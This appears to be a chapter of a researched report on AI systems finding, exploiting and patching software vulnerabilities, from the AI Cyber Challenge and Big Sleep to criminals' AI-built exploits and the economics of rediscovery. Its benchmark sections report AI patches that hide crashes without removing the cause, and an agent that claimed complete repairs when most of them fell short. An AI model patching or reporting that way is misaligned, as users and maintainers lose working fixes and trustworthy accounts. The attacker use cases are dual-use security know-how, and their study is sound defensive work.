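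To find out how hard the planted flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on them after the contest. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. They concluded that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques would have finished in the top three. But their test was easier than the contest, because they ran the fuzzer only on harnesses that they knew could reach a flaw, with 16 processor cores for each. Many of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so their emphasis on sound engineering favors the winner, though the records of systems that stopped producing results also support it.

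The contest systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed, probably mostly because of language models. One team that used only parallel fuzzing and language models found several of them. The models could work out complicated file formats from the code, such as a PDF with an embedded form, and could satisfy conditions that random changes almost never meet. However, in 15 of the 22 cases the system was told which recent code change to examine. Two flaws that no system found lay behind encryption or similar scrambling, where the models kept making mistakes.

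Patches that pass every automatic test can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding assistant, a proof of each planted flaw and asked for a patch. Its patches for 53 flaws passed all the automatic checks, but two reviewers found that only 33 of these were correct. Some of the incorrect patches hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways that its tests didn't cover. One patch to an image library produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

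Claude Code did slightly better than an agent built for security patches, which used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and correctly repaired 31 flaws. So by the time of the final, a general assistant could already match a simple specialised one at repairing flaws that someone else had found.

### What publishing the systems gives to attackers

Four teams published their systems as open-source software on the day of the results, and DARPA said the other three would follow. Open-source licences let anyone use a program for any purpose, so attackers can run these systems too. The systems cover the first half of the process, from building the target to confirming a crash, and include the prompts and search strategies that worked. They have no tool for writing exploits, because the contest gave no points for exploits.

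Running the systems is harder than downloading them. The entrants used clusters of cloud computers and spent hundreds of dollars per challenge, and their software is designed for targets with OSS-Fuzz harnesses. Zhang and colleagues see these requirements as obstacles for volunteers and small teams who want to use the systems for defence. A criminal group with stolen cloud accounts might cover the cost more easily than an unpaid maintainer.

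Attackers do use free tools made for security testing. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that an intruder used one called CAIRN during a break-in in the US aerospace industry, and that another group adapted PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia. These tools automate penetration tests, so they were closer to what an intruder needs than a contest entry that goes no further than finding a crash and writing a patch. By late 2026 attackers also had less reason to use the contest systems, since general models could do much of the same work with far less software around them.

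### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Google's project, by contrast, began as a framework for evaluating the offensive abilities of language models. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, published the framework in 2024 under the name Naptime. It gave a model specialised tools for vulnerability research and improved on the best published results in a set of security tests from Meta. Project Zero then began working with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and Naptime became Big Sleep. The method did not have to change to be useful for defence, because a test of offensive ability measures how well a model can find and trigger flaws, and a vendor wants the same done to its own code.

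Big Sleep's first major target was the database library SQLite. The team picked it because Team Atlanta's system had found a minor flaw in it during the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal, and they wanted to see if Big Sleep could find a more serious one.

The Big Sleep team used variant analysis, which starts from a known flaw or a recent change and looks for similar mistakes nearby. Attackers had been doing this by hand for years, and Project Zero kept seeing them exploit flaws closely related to ones that vendors had already fixed. The team collected recent changes to SQLite and removed the trivial ones. For each remaining change, they gave the agent the programmer's description and the altered lines, and asked it to look for related problems that might remain in the code.

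In the successful run, the agent, which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, began with a vague suspicion about how SQLite handled certain conditions in a query. It adapted a test that had come with the change, but the test needed an extension that wasn't installed. The agent searched the code for a built-in feature to use instead, wrote a new query and ran it in a debugger. SQLite crashed, though the flaw was slightly different from the one the agent had been looking for. The agent explained the cause clearly only after the crash.

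SQLite numbers the columns of a table and uses −1 as a special value for a row's own identifier. One function didn't handle this value. It used the number to calculate a position in a short list, and so wrote to memory just before the start of the list. The photo viewer's flaw is similar, except that the viewer writes past the end of its buffer. The version the agent tested had an extra check that stopped the program at this point. Users would have received a version without the check, in which the mistake would have altered a nearby memory address in a way an attacker could probably exploit.

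The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release. Project Zero thought this kind of discovery could give defenders a lasting advantage, because attackers cannot exploit a flaw that is fixed before anyone installs it. This advantage does not extend to flaws in software that people have already installed, and the same agent can also search for those.

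Project Zero also tried to find the flaw again by fuzzing, but had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. This was partly because most of SQLite's fuzzers weren't set up to test the feature, and partly because fuzzers are guided by whether they reach new code, which is little help in finding a mistake that depends on one unusual value. The team thought a fuzzer designed for the particular target would probably find at least as many vulnerabilities as their agent.

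### A flaw that attackers found first

In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another flaw in SQLite, this one already known to attackers. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, writes that Google's threat analysts knew attackers were planning to use a SQLite vulnerability soon. Google combined this intelligence with Big Sleep to identify the flaw, and reported it for patching before the attackers could exploit it. The flaw is numbered CVE-2025-6965 (The Record, *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*).

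Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence work, believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. She points out that a human would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand, under time pressure.

The case resembles that of Marta and Joel, whose notebooks matched. The attackers found a flaw in order to use it, and Google then found the same flaw in order to fix it. The two discoveries were not fully independent, because Google had learned from the attackers' preparations that there was something to look for, but it needed nothing else from them to get the flaw fixed.

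Big Sleep went on to find flaws in greater numbers. Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports that Google announced a batch of twenty in August 2025, including some in FFmpeg and in ImageMagick, a program for processing images. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) explains that Big Sleep and CodeMender, a companion tool that writes patches, now check all changes to the Chrome browser every 24 hours. In May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

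*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) gives the most recent results. Over six months, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, while Fuzzilli, a fuzzer designed for such software, found 37. Only 25 per cent of the reported bugs overlapped. That figure is probably too low, presumably because developers fix a flaw found by one tool before the other can find it. In separate experiments on flaws reported since 2023, Groß estimated the overlap at about 60 per cent. At either rate, each tool finds many flaws that the other would miss, so Groß recommends using both.

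The result also updates the Big Sleep team's cautious assessment from 2024, when agents had not yet outperformed a fuzzer built for a specific target. Two years later, the agent was finding more flaws than such a fuzzer.

### General models replace special systems

The contest systems needed many components. Shellphish, a university team that finished fifth, built one that coordinated 53. By contrast, the Anthropic researchers who found the old FFmpeg vulnerability with Claude Mythos Preview used little more than a container and a short prompt. The model did on its own much of what the contest teams had programmed by hand, such as deciding when to run a test and what to try after it failed.

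SecurityWeek reports that Mozilla found more than 270 vulnerabilities in Firefox with the help of Claude Mythos. Firefox is a hard target because its developers and outside researchers have fuzzed and reviewed it for years. Google was among roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic allowed to use the model.

Chrome's developers had already built a fairly general agent around Google's Gemini in early 2026 and used it to search the whole browser for flaws. One flaw it found was more than 13 years old. An attacker who had taken over the process displaying a web page could have used it to trick the rest of the browser into reading files on the user's computer. The developers then made the system work with other companies' models and gave it a record of every earlier Chrome vulnerability. A second agent, the critic, works separately and uses developers' notes on which parts of the browser should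 trust each other. Because a model may find different things each time, the developers run it over the same code repeatedly.

Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs in two consecutive releases in 2026, more than in the previous 23 combined. The total includes fixes of every severity, and much of the increase comes from patches drafted by language models. The developers still use fuzzing, which they find especially good at exposing bugs that arise when distant parts of the browser interact.

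General models can also find kinds of flaws that the AI Cyber Challenge barely tested. Contest entries needed an input that made a program fail visibly, so they were of little use against mistakes that cause no crash. A language model can infer what a programmer intended and notice that the code does something else. HAWK is an extreme case, because the mistake was in the mathematics and no program misbehaved. The flaws that AI finds also seem to be more serious on average. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that they are more likely than others to allow remote code execution (running commands on someone else's machine over a network). This difference may partly reflect what people ask the models to look for.

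### Criminals with an AI-made zero-day

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google's analysts believed criminals had developed with AI. The report describes several well-known criminal groups that were planning to break into many systems at once. Their exploit, a Python script, bypassed two-factor authentication (the extra check after a password) in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser.

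The flaw was a logic error. A developer had written an exception that wrongly trusted certain requests, so an attacker with a valid username and password could skip the second check. A fuzzer would have had little chance of detecting the flaw because nothing crashed and no memory was overwritten.

The analysts had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped the criminals both to find the flaw and to exploit it, though they did not think the model was Gemini. Their published evidence comes from the script, which contained long, tutorial-like explanations, a tidy textbook layout and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These are good signs that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have noticed the faulty exception and then asked a model to write the code. The analysts also argued that language models are good at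 spotting this type of mistake, which makes AI discovery plausible but does not prove it.

Google told the vendor about the flaw, and the vendor patched it. It is unclear how much harm this prevented. Google says its discovery may have stopped the attack, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) notes that the criminals' own errors had probably hindered it.

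The same report describes state-backed groups doing work that would look ordinary in a vendor's security team. One group linked to China asked Gemini to act as an expert auditing a router's software. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test proofs of concept. Others experimented with an add-on for Claude that contains more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports from a Chinese bug bounty site, so that the model would examine code more like an experienced researcher. Chrome's developers gave their agent a history of past flaws for a similar reason.

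By November 2026, attackers had automated more of the process. Riley reports that Google found a system called exploit_agent on an attacker's exposed server, next to data stolen from victims. It used several language models to compare popular web software before and after each patch, work out which flaw the patch had removed, write an exploit and run it, with no human involved. Two months earlier, Google had said that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system in use. Like Big Sleep's search of SQLite in 2024, exploit_agent starts from recent changes to the code, but it looks for flaws that programmers have just fixed rather than ones they missed, and attacks users who haven't installed the patch.

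## Whether AI systems exploit flaws better than they repair them

If attackers and defenders do the same work to find a flaw, their work differs only in whether they then write an exploit or a patch. An AI system that wrote good exploits and poor patches would help attackers more, even if it found flaws equally well for both.

### Giving one system both jobs

To compare exploiting and repairing fairly, researchers have to test both on the same flaw. Suppose they asked an AI system to exploit the photo viewer with the unchecked captions and to repair a web browser. A better score for the exploit might only mean that the viewer was easier to understand. In a paired test, the same system gets the same flaw and crash report twice, once to attack the viewer and once to repair it. Any difference in score must then come from the jobs or from how strictly the researchers judge each one.

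The researchers take the number of flaws the system could repair but not attack, subtract the number it could attack but not repair, and divide by the total. Flaws on which it succeeded at both or failed at both cancel out. A negative result means the system did better at attacking.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, ran this test on 209 publicly known memory errors. They used three systems, each a language model combined with software that lets it run tools:

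| System | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with OpenCode | 201 | 178 | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 167 | 120 | −22.5 points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenCode | 161 | 175 | +6.7 points |

The 209 flaws came from only 46 projects, and flaws in the same project tend to resemble each other. With this taken into account, the estimated advantage in attack is between 5 and 18 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and between 7 and 38 for Opus 4.7. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the estimate ranges from about 2 points in favour of attack to 15 in favour of repair, so its apparent strength in repair is statistically inconclusive. It repaired almost as many flaws as GPT-5.5 but failed at 40 more attacks, which is the main reason it looks more defensive.

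Models also differed in whether they exploited or repaired more out-of-bounds writes, the type of flaw in the photo viewer. Of 30 such flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 28 and repaired 26, while GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 23 and repaired 29.

However, both tasks were easier than real exploitation and repair. An attack succeeded if it reproduced the observable failure, so a proof of concept was enough. A repair succeeded if the patched program could be built and the failure no longer appeared, even if the program no longer worked as intended. The test therefore mostly compares triggering a flaw, which is part of discovery, with suppressing a symptom. It provides little evidence about whether the systems could have taken control of a machine or written a patch that a maintainer would accept.

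### Flaws with no published answer

A model may also have seen the fix for a public flaw in its training data. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared patches written by AI agents with the developers' original patches for the same public flaws. On average, it classed about a quarter of the agents' patches as memorised because they were so similar to the originals.

Heldt and colleagues therefore set up five further tests with no published solutions. Four used flaws that they had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately and that were still unpatched. The fifth used a variant of a communication protocol that they had constructed. Seven systems attempted both jobs in each environment. They could earn partial credit, from 0 to 1, and this time a repair had to preserve what the program did. The researchers withheld the names of the software:

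| Environment | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Repair scored higher in two environments and attack in three. In C and D0, none of the seven systems earned any credit for repair.

Four of the seven systems, including Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, did better at attack than at repair, and all four scored above 0.5 at attack. The other three, two based on OpenAI models and one on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, did better at repair and scored no more than 0.133 at attack. No system scored above 0.315 at repair. So here too, the systems that did better at repair appeared to do so mostly because they were bad at attack.

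These results are useful because the models could not have looked up the answers, but five environments are a small sample. The researchers chose software they knew well enough to judge, so it may not be typical. In a separate experiment with the newer GPT-6 Sol, removing one environment reversed the result. Repair scored 0.067 higher than attack across all 15 pairs, but 0.167 lower without environment A.

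### Why the scores share no scale

An exploit has to work only once, but a repair has to stop every input that could exploit the flaw while the program still handles every legitimate input correctly. Anyone can confirm an exploit by running it, whereas testing a repair on a thousand malicious files shows only that those thousand no longer work. For this reason, *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) describes success in attack as "self-certifying" and success in defence as the opposite.

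Suppose the photo viewer also reads captions in a second function, which makes thumbnails. A patch to the first function stops the 200-character caption from crashing the viewer when someone opens the photo, but the viewer still crashes when someone opens the folder containing that photo. A patch that rejects every photo with a caption would stop both attacks, but it would also keep users from opening harmless photos with captions.

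Adding tests can only lower the success rate of a given set of repairs, since each test is another chance to fail. The success rate for attacks depends on whether the attacker has to take control of a program or only crash it. Researchers can therefore make either side look stronger by choosing what counts as success, and a system that scores 60 per cent on repairs and 50 per cent on exploits is not necessarily better at repair.

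*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) found that defenders' advantage over attackers depended on how success was defined. In each of 23 live matches, two teams of AI agents defended identical machines while attacking each other's. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3 per cent of cases, while attackers got into the other machine in 28.3 per cent. But the defenders' rate fell to 23.9 per cent if the machine's services also had to stay available, and to 15.2 per cent if they had to keep every intruder out as well. Neither lower rate differs significantly from the attackers'. Defenders also had more access, since they had the administrator's password for their own machine, while attackers had only a network address.

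### Repairs under stricter tests

Shen and colleagues measured how much AI repair scores depend on weak tests. They gave eleven agents 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, each with a proof of concept, and altered the code so that a memorised patch would not fit. They then generated many variants of each proof of concept and checked that the patched program still gave the right results on harmless inputs.

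The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original proof of concept in 97.2 per cent of cases and all the variants in 81.7 per cent. Only 59.2 per cent of its patches stopped all the variants and kept the program working correctly. The three leading systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, running on newer models than they had used in the contest, scored between 29.6 and 48.4 per cent.

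Many of the bad patches were in the wrong place, because agents tended to add a check where the program crashed even if the mistake was somewhere else. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose proper fix lay outside the functions running at the time of the crash, so the best agent's score of 59.2 per cent probably understates how well it repairs ordinary flaws.

Testing whether the software still works can catch bad patches in other languages too. In *Vul4Py* (2026), which covers 100 flaws in Python programs, such tests rejected one in eight patches that had stopped the exploit.

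Another way to test a patch is to attack it again. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had one agent write a patch and another look for a way around it. In 41 per cent of runs, the attacking agent found a different working exploit after the patch had stopped its first one. The patching agent then had to block both exploits. With this process, the final patches blocked 84.7 per cent of known attack routes, up from 78.1 per cent for patches that Claude Code wrote in a single attempt.

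Human developers also write incomplete fixes. Iranmanesh and colleagues found attacks that still worked after the official fixes. Developers closed 14 of these gaps only later, in some cases years later. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7 per cent failed to remove the flaw completely. A fair comparison would therefore hold AI patches to the standard that human patches meet.

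Heldt and colleagues also looked for second exploits in their nonpublic environments. They examined 524 intervals in which the software did not change and the original exploit no longer worked. In 92 of them, about one in six, at least one other exploit succeeded. In some of these intervals the defender had not finished patching, so the figure is not a failure rate for finished patches.

They then let attackers and defenders take turns. The defender changed the code, and the attacker could read the patch before responding. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but it also won if the patch stopped the program from building or working properly. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many of the 115 wins came from a new exploit. The rounds were also not independent, because the same agents carried on from one to the next with the same software. The result shows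 that the defenders almost never produced a complete repair in these five environments, but not that attackers can get around 98 per cent of AI patches.

An agent's own assessment of its patch is of little help. The agent reported a complete repair in 12 of the nonpublic repair attempts with known scores, and nine of those 12 earned less than full credit.

### Exploits under stricter tests

Attack scores also fall when researchers require more than a crash. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), AI agents received compiled programs from before and after a security patch, without source code or a description of the flaw. The best agent worked out how to trigger the flaw in 88 of 100 tasks, but in only 20 did it complete an exploit, which meant retrieving a secret the program should have protected. When the researchers switched on standard protections against memory attacks, the agent repeated two of those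 20.

The agents in this test ran with their safety restrictions disabled, so refusals do not explain the low score. Access to the patched version helped the best agent attack, raising its success rate from 10 to 25 per cent on a subset of 20 tasks.

Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, likewise treat exploitation as a separate task. They give agents an input that already triggers a flaw and ask them to develop it into an attack that, for example, runs code or reads forbidden files. Their 898 cases include flaws in the Linux kernel and in Chrome's V8. The best models succeeded on what the researchers call a "non-trivial fraction" of them.

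AI systems may be better at exploiting flaws than repairing them in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent at draining funds from vulnerable contracts in a simulated environment. Agents did worse at finding and repairing the flaws. OpenAI attributes this partly to the attacker's clear goal, because an agent can keep trying until the money is gone. Agents searching for flaws sometimes stopped after finding one.

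In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested whether such scores carry over to real attacks. They collected 22 thefts that happened after every tested model had been released, and recreated the state of the blockchain just before each one. The best agent detected 65 per cent of the flaws, but none of the five agents carried out a profitable attack on any of the contracts. The agents had to gather information from the blockchain and prepare the necessary tokens without hints, steps that the simulated tests had made easier. The agents dated from early 2026, so newer ones might succeed.

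### Tests that score discovery as well

The first benchmarks to compare attack and defence on the same flaws appeared in 2025. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how the choice of task and software affects the result.

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 200 known flaws in C and C++ programs. The best agents produced a proof of concept for 18.0 per cent of the flaws and a patch for 34.0 per cent. The higher rate for patches may not mean that defence is easier, because the agents writing patches were given a working proof of concept, which the others had to create. The patches were also checked only against that proof of concept, with no test of whether the program still worked.

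By September 2026, Shen and colleagues had found that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3 per cent of the patching tasks in an enlarged version of SEC-bench. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a harder successor that tests only proofs of concept, the best agent solved 58 per cent. These figures do not establish whether patching is easier than writing proofs of concept either, because they come from different tasks and models.

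*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) scored AI systems separately on detecting an unknown flaw, exploiting a known one and patching a known one. It used 40 flaws, found in 25 real systems, for which companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. One flaw let a customer of a web service delete another customer's project. The exploit was a request to delete the project, and the patch made the service check that the project belonged to the requester's organisation.

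The researchers ran some models both in commercial coding tools and in a simple agent of their own that could only type commands:

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Simple agent with o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Simple agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

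Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at patching than exploiting in Claude Code, but the reverse was true in the simple agent. This is probably because coding tools make it easier to edit files, which helps more with patching than with exploiting. Codex with o3 also refused to continue on safety grounds 14.1 per cent of the time, which may have lowered its exploit score. Whether a model seems better at attack or defence therefore depends partly on the software around it, and tests that compare the two skills measure the model and software together.

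The eight agents in the study patched flaws worth $69,508 in total and detected flaws worth $9,700, based on the bounties that companies had paid for them. Exploits have no matching figure because the harm from an attack is harder to price. The totals therefore show that patching known flaws was easier than finding new ones, but not whether the agents would have done more good than harm.

Newer tests follow a flaw from discovery to repair. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 920 versions of real programs, each with at least one known flaw. Given a proof of concept and a crash report, GPT-5.4 repaired 87.1 per cent of the flaws. When it had to find a flaw itself, it triggered one in 67.9 per cent of the programs and repaired nearly all of these, producing a successful patch in 65.9 per cent of all the programs. Discovery was the main obstacle, although the researchers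 note that some of the successful patches were shallow.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set a harder task. They planted new flaws in 250 programs and did not tell the agents what kind of flaw to look for or how many places needed fixing. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, found and repaired everything required in 67.1 per cent of its attempts. A much cheaper agent, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so in 57.6 per cent, at about four cents an attempt.

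### Consequences for the strong and weak claims

In the paired tests, AI systems sometimes showed the ability to exploit a flaw without the ability to repair it, and sometimes the reverse. This contradicts the strong claim that the two abilities always come together. In 20 of the 209 public flaws, a program went on using memory after releasing it. Opus 4.7 triggered all 20 but repaired only 11. In one set of cryptographic tasks by Heldt and colleagues, six systems scored zero for attacking a weak algorithm but averaged 0.75 for repairing it, probably because a programmer can replace a weak cipher with a strong one without knowing how to break either.

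The weak claim, that attack and defence share only the discovery of flaws, fits these results better. Paired tests cannot prove it, because they tell the agent much of what it would otherwise have to discover. Tests that vary how much an agent knows give better evidence. In BountyBench, no agent detected more than 12.5 per cent of the flaws unaided, but when given a report of the flaw, every agent exploited at least 32.5 per cent and patched at least 35 per cent. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which hints raised an agent's exploit score on EVMbench from 65.2 to 95.7 per cent. Heldt and colleagues found that telling agents where to look in the code improved repairs in three of their five nonpublic environments. In seven pairs of attack runs with GPT-6 Sol, such hints helped once, hurt twice and made no difference in four.

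An agent thus often lacks knowledge of the flaw, whether its job is to exploit or repair it. A model that improved only at finding flaws would help defenders write more patches and attackers write more exploits. The two sides might not gain equally. Attackers would gain less where a program's protections make exploits hard to finish, and defenders would gain less where a quick patch leaves another way in.

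## How long a finding stays private

Marta and Joel found the same flaw in the photo viewer without knowing of each other's work. Researchers call it rediscovery when a second party independently finds a vulnerability someone already knows about. Marta protects users by reporting the flaw first if Joel was likely to find it anyway. But if nobody else would ever have found it, her report may create the danger she wants to remove, because the company's patch and warning would reveal the flaw to attackers, who could use it against everyone who had not yet installed the patch.

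Marta can't tell which of these is true. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) point out in *Taking Stock* that someone who discovers a flaw can't be sure of being the only person who knows about it, and that the chance of someone else finding it rises every day. Marta can only estimate that chance from how often other people's findings have overlapped.

### When reporting a flaw reduces harm

Rescorla expressed the problem as a formula in 2004. Someone has just found a flaw in a widely used program and can either tell the vendor or keep quiet. The formula has three quantities:

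- C_pub is the cost of break-ins after the flaw becomes public, on machines that still lack the patch.
- C_priv is the cost of break-ins while only a small circle of attackers knows about the flaw.
- p_r is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw if the finder keeps quiet.

The cost of each choice depends on whether an attacker would have rediscovered the flaw:

| Choice | Nobody rediscovers it | An attacker rediscovers it |
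|---|---|---|
| Report | C_pub | C_pub |
| Keep quiet | 0 | C_priv + C_pub |

Reporting prevents private exploitation but makes the public cost certain. Keeping quiet costs nothing if the flaw stays hidden. If an attacker finds it, users suffer both costs, because the secret eventually gets out and public exploitation follows. The expected cost of silence is therefore p_r × (C_priv + C_pub), and reporting reduces expected harm only if

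p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

or, after dividing both sides, if p_r is greater than C_pub / (C_priv + C_pub).

Suppose public exploitation of the photo viewer would do 100 units of damage. If private exploitation would do 50, the threshold is 100/150, or about 0.67, so Marta should report the flaw only if attackers have more than a two in three chance of finding it. If private exploitation would do 300, perhaps because a spy agency would use the flaw against dissidents, the threshold falls to 100/400, or 0.25. Rescorla thought private exploitation was unlikely to add even 10 per cent to the total damage, since somebody soon notices when a flaw is heavily used. That would put the threshold above 0.9.

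The formula overstates the benefit of reporting in one respect, because it treats every rediscoverer as an attacker. The second finder might be another honest researcher, who would report the flaw later and do no harm in the meantime.

Rescorla also considered what happens if attackers eventually rediscover every flaw, so that p_r equals 1. Even then, reporting at once may not be better, because most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now. Economists allow for this by discounting future costs by some percentage a year. Rescorla calculated that, with an average wait of about four years before rediscovery, the cost of silence falls to 89 per cent of its full value at a discount rate of 3 per cent, and to 66 per cent at 12 per cent. In the example with costs of 50 and 100, the total cost of silence falls from 150 to about 134 at the lower rate, which still favours reporting,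 and to 99 at the higher rate, almost exactly the cost of reporting at once.

None of this applies to a flaw that attackers are already using, because reporting it has an immediate benefit. The result also depends on how quickly people install patches, since faster patching lowers C_pub and therefore the threshold.

### Whether researchers look in the same places

Rescorla argued that p_r was small. He assumed that each remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found. The chance of rediscovering a particular flaw is then no greater than the share of all flaws that people ever find. If the photo viewer contained 1,000 flaws and people only ever found 50 of them, the chance that someone else would find Marta's would be at most 5 per cent. His data on 1,391 real flaws did not rule out a supply of flaws so large that p_r was close to zero.

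Rescorla acknowledged that assuming people find flaws in random order weakens the case for reporting them. If everyone found flaws in the same order, somebody else would soon find any flaw that one person kept quiet about. Thor Lancelot Simon raised this objection on a cryptography mailing list in June 2004, writing that, in his long experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question needed more study, but that obvious and serious bugs often lasted for years without anyone publishing them, which suggested that people find bugs fairly independently.

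A flaw that has gone unnoticed for years may not stay private for long once someone finds it. Its long survival shows that it was hard to find with the methods of the time, but the tool or idea used to find it is often available to others too. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years. Then Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently and reported it within days of each other.

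Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, gives several reasons why different people find the same flaw. They use similar tools, and the part of a program that matters for security may be small. When someone describes a new type of mistake, others look for it in popular software. New kinds of target also attract many researchers. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in the libraries that operating systems use to handle images. Newly released software also has obvious flaws that many users may notice.

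### Measurements from before AI

Ozment tested the assumption with Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, in which Microsoft sometimes thanked more than one person for reporting a flaw. Two people named together might have been collaborators, so Ozment checked their published accounts or asked them by email. Of 182 flaws with a named reporter, 14 (7.69 per cent) had at least two independent reporters. The true rate was probably higher, since Microsoft may not have named every later reporter, and few people report a flaw that already has a patch.

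Herr and colleagues collected a much larger sample of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the records of four open-source projects. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it, which was true of 12.7 per cent of the flaws overall. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 per cent for Firefox, 21.9 per cent for the Android operating system and 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL figure is based on just two duplicates among 57 flaws. The project's records were also incomplete, since they did not show that two groups had found Heartbleed.

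In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report. But the counts are sensitive to record-keeping. In the first version of Herr and colleagues' paper, the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher. The researchers lowered them after learning, among other things, that Google's automatic fuzzing system had created some of the Chrome duplicates by reporting bugs it had already reported.

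The third study comes closest to measuring how long an attacker's finding stays private. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed about 200 exploits from a company that develops them for private use. They give the company the pseudonym BUSBY and say that governments use many of its products. For each exploit, they checked whether anyone had since made the underlying flaw public.

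Outsiders discovered and disclosed 0.87 per cent of the flaws in the stockpile in a typical 90-day period, 5.76 per cent in a typical year, and about 40 per cent over the full 14 years. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after the company found the flaw. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the availability of source code reliably predicted how long an exploit would last. Most exploits remained usable for far longer than the median of 22 days it took to build one.

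The last column below shows how these rates bear on Rescorla's condition. If each rate were the true value of p_r, private exploitation would have to cost this many times as much as public exploitation before reporting reduced expected harm:

| Study | Who found the same flaw | Rate | Required C_priv ÷ C_pub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Two people reporting to Microsoft | 7.7% before the patch | 12 |
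| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | Two parties reporting to Google | 10.8% before disclosure | 8 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | Two parties reporting to Google | 21.9% before disclosure | 4 |
| Ablon and Bogart | An exploit developer and the public | 5.8% in a year | 16 |
| Ablon and Bogart | An exploit developer and the public | 40% in 14 years | 1.5 |

On these figures, Ozment was right that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but it was not common enough to settle the argument in favour of reporting. However, the requirement looks harder to meet than it is, because most of these rates cover a year or less, while Rescorla's p_r covers the whole time in which an attacker might find the flaw.

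### Why the rates differ

Herr and colleagues compared people who were all reporting flaws to the same vendor, often with similar tools and for the same rewards. Ablon and Bogart compared one company of exploit developers with the public. Such a company looks for flaws that will be useful in an operation, and may search parts of a program that volunteers find too tedious. Others probably take longer to find flaws of that kind. This is consistent with figures that Herr and colleagues obtained from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, which show that researchers duplicated 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws but more than a quarter of those in the next two grades.

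The studies also count duplicates over different periods. A vendor stops receiving duplicate reports of a flaw soon after it publishes a patch, so a project that takes months to fix its flaws will record more duplicates than one that takes a week. The RAND study followed flaws for years, and its rediscovery rate rises from less than 1 per cent to 40 per cent as the period lengthens.

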